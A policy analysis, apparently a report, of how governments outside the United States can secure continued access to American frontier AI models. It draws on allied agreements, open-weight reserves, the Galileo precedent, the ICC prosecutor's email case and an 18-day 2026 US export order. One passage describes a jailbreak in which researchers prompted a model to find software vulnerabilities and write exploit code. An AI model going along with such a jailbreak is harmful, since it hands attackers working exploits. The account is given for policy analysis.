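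The review is based on public announcements and covers only products that their sellers describe as sovereign. It can show who owns and operates each part of a system, but not how the system would behave if the American supplier withdrew. Singh and Sengupta suggest asking vendors which components would still work on the first day if export controls tightened overnight. A foreign model running on a domestic operator's machines might keep working. But if a ministry reaches the model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own service, storing its files in a domestic data centre would not preserve its access to the model.

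## Rely on allies, with guarantees and a reserve

Many ministries will keep using American models through the developer's own service, because the best models usually appear there first and a ministry needs no data centre to use them. Some advisers think this is the right choice for most public work, provided the government prepares for an interruption. They recommend buying frontier models from allies, negotiating guarantees of continued access, and keeping a weaker system in reserve.

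### The cost of using weaker models

Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that "middle powers", broadly the larger economies other than the United States and China, should import frontier AI because holding back is also dangerous. Without it, their companies would have to compete against firms with better tools, and their security services would face attackers who already have near-frontier models, whether stolen, stripped of safeguards or openly published. Leicht also expects that if companies and campaigners use AI to produce regulatory filings and legal challenges in bulk, government officials without similar tools will not keep up.

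The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, took a similar view in January 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it thinks countries need some domestic computing power for their most important functions, but will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI already available to them. This advice suits Larry Ellison, whose foundation has been the institute's largest donor and whose company, Oracle, sells cloud services to governments. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) makes the same case more mildly, advising most countries to invest where they are already strong and rely on trusted partners for the rest.

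Leicht most strongly criticizes governments that fund a national company in the hope of catching up with the leading AI companies. Such a project fails slowly. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into it hear that all is going well and wait another year, and they push their own offices to buy its products to keep it alive. Leicht jokes that French civil servants start every meeting by spending five minutes logging in to a home-grown video tool that doesn't work, and then switch to a phone call. Inferior products like this hamper a government's work every day, whereas foreign providers may never cut off access.

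The strength of this argument depends on how much better the best model is at a given job. Leicht admits that not every use will need the very best AI. An office that translates letters would lose little by using last year's model, while a team hunting for security flaws might lose a great deal. Fast adoption also makes an interruption worse. A benefits office that has used AI for five years may have lost the staff who could do the work without it. The danger of slow adoption is therefore a good reason to start using foreign models, but a reserve is still needed.

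### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

Advocates of relying on allies also argue that the dependence is mutual. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this gives the developers a commercial reason not to withdraw their services. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Leicht therefore considers it the least likely of three risks, each of which has its own remedy.

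| Risk | How it would happen | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | The supplier raises prices or keeps back its best version | Software that lets an office swap one model for another |
| A squeeze on supply | Companies divert scarce computing power to training or to customers at home | Inference from several companies and countries, with some domestic capacity |
| A complete cut-off | The provider state or its companies stop service | Secure domestic systems for national security work, and a developer in an allied country to fall back on |

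Leicht suggests the French company Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies, whose custom might also keep it in business.

The prospect of losing revenue strongly deters a company from cutting off every foreign customer for years, but it does much less to deter it from cutting off a single country. A company that stopped serving a state of five million people would lose very little revenue. Revenue also gives little protection against reduced access, because a supplier short of chips can blame the shortage, and the customer cannot easily prove that politics played a part. And a government can override its companies' interest in foreign sales, as Washington did in June 2026.

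Some dependent states have leverage. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to use such strengths in negotiations over access to models. But this leverage belongs mainly to the Netherlands and Taiwan, and using it would hurt their companies. Countries without it, such as Portugal and New Zealand, could benefit only by negotiating in a group, which is why Leicht recommends joint negotiations.

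### Woodward and Rogoyski's proposals

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski published the fullest plan for managing the risk. They would first add the loss of a foreign AI model to the national risk register, a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, such as floods and pandemics. Operators of hospitals and power grids would cover the same event in their continuity plans, and public buyers would cover it in their purchasing terms. These steps cost little and would not keep any service running by themselves, but they would make someone responsible for finding out which services would stop without the model.

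Next, they recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different provider states, and an open-weight model as a reserve. A ministry that refuses Chinese services will probably end up with two American suppliers. That protects it if one company goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, but a single order from the US government could cut off both, so nearly all its protection against an American cut-off would come from the open-weight reserve.

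Woodward and Rogoyski therefore set conditions for that reserve. The government should store the weights itself and have enough chips to run them. Access to an open model through somebody else's cloud can be cut off as easily as access to a closed model. The chips are the harder condition to meet, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 for running Kimi K3. A government could use the chips for research or routine drafting in normal times and reassign them in an emergency.

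Woodward and Rogoyski's most practical proposal is to regularly test the reserve by switching security-critical work to it from the foreign model. Instructions officials have refined for one model often work badly with another, and connected software may require answers in a particular format. Testing reveals these problems while the foreign model is still available. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that a sudden withdrawal would then "degrade capability rather than remove it".

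They also want contracts to give customers notice and help with moving to another supplier, "where these can be obtained". Small customers have little power to change a large developer's standard terms, and Leicht adds that customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of ordinary access. A well-drafted contract could still require a company to give, say, six months' warning before it retires a model, but it could not make the company disobey its own government. Commercial contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when the law forbids it to perform.

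Only the provider state can deal with that problem, so Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate. They ask for published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if a state breaks its word. They also advise provider states to set up schemes that keep models available to allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency teams when general access stops. This request is probably the easiest to grant, because Washington could still withdraw a dangerous model from the public and would have to trust only a short list of foreign institutions that it could check in advance.

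The United States already follows some of this advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Washington would find it hard to object if allies took the same precautions.

The rest of the plan aims to build longer-term strength through shared computing centres for small countries, experts who can test models, and training for the people who will run them. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn against neglecting basic computer security. They judge that, for a state with little money, a pound spent protecting essential services almost certainly buys more safety today than a pound spent training a model.

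Nearly all these measures deal with denial. A promise to keep an American service running does nothing about disclosure.

### What existing agreements promise

No published agreement with a provider state or an AI company is known to give a foreign government an enforceable right to continued access to frontier models. The agreements differ mainly in how close they come to providing one.

Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, with OpenAI that July and with Google DeepMind in December. Governments generally use such memoranda to record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. OpenAI has also made deals with many countries for data centres and services, but Leicht considers most of them too limited to supply a national economy.

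Leicht considers the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2025, the nearest thing to a good agreement. It covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but explicitly creates no legal rights or obligations. The United States suspended it that December, reportedly because of disagreements over food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. Britain's closest ally was therefore willing to withhold technology cooperation to gain ground in a trade dispute.

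American export packages are more substantial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support groups of companies that sell bundles of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad, with federal loans and guarantees. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told other governments in February 2026 to seek "strategic autonomy" and rapid adoption rather than full self-sufficiency. He said they could build on American technology and still keep sensitive data within their borders.

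But the president's order also requires every package to comply with American export controls. Under those rules, the Commerce Department can change, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. A country that buys a package may get good equipment on good terms, but it is still subject to the law that Washington used in June 2026. Large investors have accepted similar limits. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has secured a framework for a vast data centre campus, subject to American export conditions.

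The main US alliance on AI is Pax Silica, which seeks to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other AI inputs. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity on 25 June. At the time, the American order was still keeping Anthropic's most advanced models from foreigners. When The National asked about those restrictions, a State Department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, which is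 a promise about the signatories' own laws.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and plans for five working groups. The signatories want to reduce excessive dependence so that countries keep their access to critical technologies, and they endorse "mutually beneficial access" to new ones.

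Those phrases are the closest the allies have come to a joint promise on access, but they are too general to settle a dispute. They do not specify which models the promise covers, how much notice a government must give, or who would decide whether a government had broken the promise. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends Pax Silica as a whole, but notes that critics also call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

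The declaration could even support a future restriction. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies from undue access. They define those technologies to include software that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. A model that can find and exploit security flaws could easily fit the definition, so Washington might cite the declaration to justify limiting who may use the model.

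| Agreement | What it offers a dependent state | Obstacle to enforcing access |
|---|---|---|
| Company memoranda | Cooperation with a leading developer | Usually record intentions only |
| Tech Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Cooperation on AI and other technologies | Text disclaims legal obligations; suspended within months |
| American export packages | Chips, cloud services and models, with financing | American export controls still apply |
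| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | General support for access, and working groups | No treaty-like obligations |

Governments have firmer supply arrangements for other goods. The US Defense Department has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen allies. An allied defence ministry can ask the department to give its order priority, and if the department agrees, the American manufacturer must by law fill that order ahead of ordinary ones. The department can refuse, but the ally has a set procedure to follow and a known official to ask. No comparable procedure is known to exist for AI models.

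A 1974 treaty requires members of the International Energy Agency to hold oil reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. This is a strong precedent for cooperation, but it gives little support for relying on a supplier's word. Oil importers founded the agency after Arab producers had cut them off, and its protection comes from the importers' own stocks. A close equivalent for AI would be a group of dependent states that shared chips and stored model weights, regardless of what Washington promised. Leicht objects that nobody can stockpile AI capability. That is true of access to the newest closed models, but a file of open weights is a kind of stockpile, although newer models soon overtake it.

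### Why Europe built Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best-known case in which allies refused to rely on an American promise. By May 2000 the United States had removed a deliberate error of up to about 100 metres from the civilian GPS signal and had promised to provide the signal free of charge. Europeans still went ahead with their own system, and President Jacques Chirac of France warned in 2001 that Europe risked becoming a vassal without it.

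Washington objected, partly because one of Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal. In wartime, American forces would have had trouble jamming the European signal without jamming their own. In 2004 the two sides agreed on a different signal design that let American forces jam Galileo without jamming their own signal. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the European Commission proposed it. By then it had cost European taxpayers more than €10 billion. Russia and China also invested heavily in their own systems.

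Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when a state controls something the whole world depends on, even its friends will build their own version, "because assurances are never fully credible". They expect the problem to be worse for AI, since private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors own the models. But Washington did not cut its European allies off from GPS while they built a replacement, so the precedent does not show that Europe's fear was realistic.

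Europe also kept using GPS. Ordinary phones combine signals from both systems, so when Galileo's main services failed for about six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices kept using the American signal. Europe ended up with two suppliers and automatic failover, which is what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend for AI. This is easy in navigation because the signals are free and one cheap chip can receive them all. Switching between AI models takes more work, and a replacement that arrived after 18 years would be useless because AI models become outdated within months.

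The United States also reassured its allies by doing more than repeating its promise. In 2007 it announced that it would build its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature that degraded the civilian signal. It could still jam signals over a battlefield, but it could not use the new satellites to degrade the service worldwide. A state that provides AI could do something similar by letting an ally install a licensed model on isolated government machines, where the provider state could not switch it off.

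Britain learned from Galileo that access can also depend on membership. It helped pay for the satellite navigation system as an EU member, but after it voted to leave, the EU refused to give it the same access to the encrypted service for governments. Ministers considered building a British system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. The terms of access changed because the political relationship had changed, even though none of the governments involved was hostile.

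### British MPs doubt their allies

Six years later, British members of Parliament raised the same worry about AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, less than a week after foreign users regained access to Anthropic's more widely used model. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026), the committee cited the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and later limits on OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. It also found "no coherent strategic framework" for choosing scientific partners and deciding what Britain wants from them.

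The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons two days later that the American decision had proved that "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). Britain sorts critical technologies into those it should own, those it should develop with partners and those it only needs access to. Onwurah said the government applies this scheme too generally to guide real decisions. The committee wants ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the main supply-chain dependencies, and use the results to guide investment and purchasing.

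Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee also criticised the government for interpreting sovereignty as leverage. This criticism bears on the case for relying on allies because Leicht, like Woodward and Rogoyski, expects dependent states to bargain with whatever strengths they have. Britain has leading universities and a respected AI testing institute, but neither kept the models available in June.

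The committee is more convincing on the lack of a plan than on the behaviour of allies. It began its inquiry in April 2025, more than a year before the American order, and focused mainly on health, quantum technology and space. Its warning about AI therefore rests largely on a recent event rather than a detailed study of how public services use foreign models. It mainly wanted ministers to say where Britain must own a technology and where access is enough, and it did not ask for a wholly British AI industry.

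Departments normally have two months to give a formal reply to such a report, but ministers gave their views sooner. In April Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that international partnerships help to build British technological sovereignty, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2026). The day after the report appeared, the technology secretary told the committee that she would like Britain to have sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. Onwurah welcomed the clarity. But the secretary's aims go beyond anything Britain has paid for. Woodward and Rogoyski find that current British programmes buy computing power, testing and national models, and do not aim to match the leading American developers. In their view, Britain cannot buy continued access to American frontier models on its own, so its remaining exposure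 is mainly a matter for diplomacy.

### How long a guarantee has to last

The Galileo precedent suggests that no promise of permanent access will be fully believable. Defenders of reliance on allies can reply that a dependent state only needs a promise that lasts long enough for it to switch to an alternative. If a ministry can switch models in three months and Washington has promised six months' notice, a withdrawal would be expensive and inconvenient, but no public service would stop.

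If a guarantee gives less notice than a government needs to switch suppliers, a reserve can cover the remaining time. Suppose a tax office needs 18 months to move all its work to another supplier, and its guarantee gives six months' notice. Its reserve must handle the essential work for the other 12. With no notice, the reserve must start at once and last the full 18 months. The government can improve its position by negotiating longer notice, or on its own by making its systems easier to switch or building a better reserve.

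A promise to give notice before interfering works well against ordinary political risk. A provider state that wants to press an ally over trade, or to favour its own customers when chips are scarce, loses little by promising to wait first. This promise is also easier to believe than a promise never to interfere, because the state can keep it and still act once the notice period ends.

Guaranteed notice works poorly in an emergency. If American officials learn that a model can help attackers break into power stations, they will not want to leave it running for six months because of a treaty, and a sensible treaty would probably include an exception for such cases. The June 2026 order reportedly followed a discovery of this kind. A dependent state would do better to ask that a few named institutions keep their access during an emergency than to ask for notice to everyone.

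The reply also holds only if the ministry has a comparable model to switch to. If the order covers every American frontier model and the ministry will not use Chinese ones, six months' notice gives it time for an orderly move to its reserve, but it will have no equal replacement. How much it loses would then depend on the quality of the model it has stored.

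## Would a friendly government cut off access?

How much a government should pay for guarantees and reserves depends partly on how likely a friendly state is to interrupt the service. Two recent cases offer evidence. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. In June 2026 an American order led a company to withdraw two AI models from all users worldwide. Washington does not appear to have aimed either measure at an allied government, but the second cut off allies too.

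### The prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, accusing the court of unfounded actions against the United States and Israel. The sanctions barred American companies from supplying Khan with services. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on Justice Info, puts the maximum penalty for violating them at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

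In May 2025, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

Microsoft gave several explanations. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had not stopped services to the court. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a spokesperson had earlier described a process, carried out in contact with the court, "that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives a third version, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. The court declined to comment.

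These statements could all be true. Smith denied cutting off the court, while the Associated Press had reported that one man lost his account. Microsoft may have told the court that it could not legally serve Khan and left the court's staff to move him. In that case, Microsoft would not have closed the account itself, but Khan would still have lost it because of an American order.

Microsoft's lawyers have since looked for a way to avoid a repeat. According to heise online, they concluded that the company only provides a platform, and that customers decide which of their employees may use it. This reading would help an institution with one sanctioned official, but not if Washington sanctioned the whole institution. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering doing so. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that such sanctions would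 "bring things to a halt".

To prepare for that, the court made backup copies of evidence, and on 31 October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). By the end of the year, the United States had sanctioned ten more judges and prosecutors. The court was still using Microsoft products, and its prosecutors had a five-year contract for an evidence platform from Relativity, a Chicago company.

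The court's later plans show how hard it is to do without frontier models. In August 2026 it published *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026), which asks companies to register their interest before a formal tender. A gateway is software that passes each request to one of several models, so that a customer can change models without rebuilding its systems. The gateway would protect the court if one supplier dropped out, but sanctions on the whole court would probably remove all the American models at once.

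The case is weak evidence about friendly governments. It involved one user and a court that Washington openly opposed, and the parties still dispute who closed the account. It is better evidence about companies, which may stop more services than sanctions require because the rules are vague and the penalties are severe. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has been talking to its suppliers to prevent this.

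### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The White House resisted the company's plans to widen that group, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

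On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. This requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

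The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the next day. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

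On Friday 26 June, Lutnick eased the ban for the first time by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100, all US institutions. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use Mythos too. Fable stayed under the ban. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

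On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Glasswing's foreign members did not get Mythos back automatically. Anthropic said on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners.

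### Why the government acted

Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was.

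The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort after the company refused.

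Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws found with it were minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read and repair a particular piece of software. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

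Anthropic is an interested party, but its account is specific enough to check, and the government has not published evidence against it. If a Chinese model could do the same thing, keeping Fable from foreigners did little to protect American networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an official risk evaluation and not on a phone call from Jassy, but he did not describe the evaluation's results.

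A jailbreak also doesn't explain why the ban depended on nationality, since an American criminal could type the same prompt. Officials may have used export law, which applies to foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available. They may also have been worried about who already had Mythos. Semafor reported that the United States thought some partners were too closely linked to China, and that the concern involved a South Korean telecoms company. Personal hostility may have contributed too, because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models.

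A ministry in Seoul or Paris would have lost access whichever explanation is right. None of the reasons given concerned the ministry's conduct, so good relations with Washington could not have prevented the loss.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

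The procedure has few checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need their approval. According to S&P Global (2026), no interagency review took place before the June order.

Lutnick cited two main provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers exports that might serve the military intelligence agencies of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce used this provision to exclude all foreigners. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The four House members asked whether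 Commerce had skipped the public notice and consultation between agencies that the act requires.

Both provisions apply only to exports, and when someone in Madrid uses Fable, it is not obvious that anything has been exported. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the prompt and the answer cross the border.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control. The model's weights are the easiest to treat as technology under export law, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Particular answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to build something already controlled, such as hacking software. The order covered access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit into the law.

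For foreigners inside the United States, the government would rely on the "deemed exports" rule. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. But the rule applies only if the company actually releases the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling such use a release is "a considerable stretch".

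Commerce's best reply would be that a user can extract some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export.

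The House also acted as if there were a gap in the law when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. If it became law, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for restricting that access.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had applied similar reasoning in February, when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also told the court that losing the models was eroding its viability as a business, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing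 Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling.

The order's legal weakness gave foreign users little protection. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, as almost any company would when the penalties include prison. Even if a court had eventually ruled against Commerce, the models would have been unavailable in the meantime. A foreign government should therefore ask how quickly a provider would comply with a legally doubtful order, as well as whether the order is lawful.

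Sanctions may be a legally stronger way to cut off a chosen target. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so their application to something used over a network is less in doubt. But the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and Legion has argued that Fable's output qualifies. An institution in open conflict with Washington, like the ICC, should worry most about sanctions, while an ally is more likely to lose access under a general export order that doesn't exempt it.

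### What allies lost

The order affected allied security teams that had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order barred international partners' cyber defenders along with everyone else. The teams had some alternatives, because the order named only one company. On 22 June, while Mythos was still unavailable, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the updated model scored 85.6 per cent on a test that involved reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. OpenAI also expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU.

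In this case, a second American supplier was a useful backup, although Washington could have restricted it just as easily. Officials never explained why they treated two similar models so differently. An ally would have learned little about whether a model was likely to remain available by looking at its capabilities.

The leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, in the week after the order. Diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said that several delegations talked to Lutnick at the opening dinner on 15 June about wider access for "trusted partners", which could have meant countries or companies. A White House official said only that the administration had an open line of communication with allies. Eleven days after the dinner, the exemption went to American institutions, and Axios'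 *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

European reactions were angry but practical. Some members of the European Parliament called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and demanded more European AI. The European Commission, however, was in effect asking for more of the technology that Washington had just withdrawn. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

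Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a say in the decisions, so that partners could apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it gains if governments look for one.

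The argument continued at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, mostly in private. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only a few countries, including Britain, could initially evaluate Mythos. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. An ally that receives a model like Mythos months late may have to defend itself with weaker tools than its attackers use.

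### Control before release

By the time the Commerce Department lifted the order, the US government was already influencing the release of another company's model. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted a restricted launch for GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied the next day by opening the model to a small group of partners, telling the government who they were, and postponing the general release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

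No published order required OpenAI to wait. Fear of a similar shutdown cannot fully explain why it did, because it had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the shutdown. But Commerce had just taken a rival's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

The government then turned to the choice of early users. In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies'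 releases. The denial does not rule out CNBC's account, because officials could control a list of early users without formally approving the release, which is much how the launch of GPT-5.6 had worked.

The rules for all this remain secret. Executive Order 14409 set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary framework on testing models before release. The administration met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The administration had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

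Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the new arrangements were voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's official testers, who had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, and to any ministry that hopes to try a model before depending on it.

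The San Francisco Declaration of November did not settle whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. No published version of the framework is known as of early December 2026.

### An aberration or a reusable instrument?

People who regard the June order as an aberration can point out that the government reversed it in 18 days, after protests from the security industry and members of both parties. The order also conflicted with a programme Trump had launched a year earlier to sell American AI abroad, with faster reviews of export licences. Sacks, who had defended the order, warned later in June that the United States would abandon its strategy of promoting innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The legal basis was doubtful, and the quarrel with Anthropic was unusually personal. On this view, officials have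 learned how damaging a shutdown is and will avoid another.

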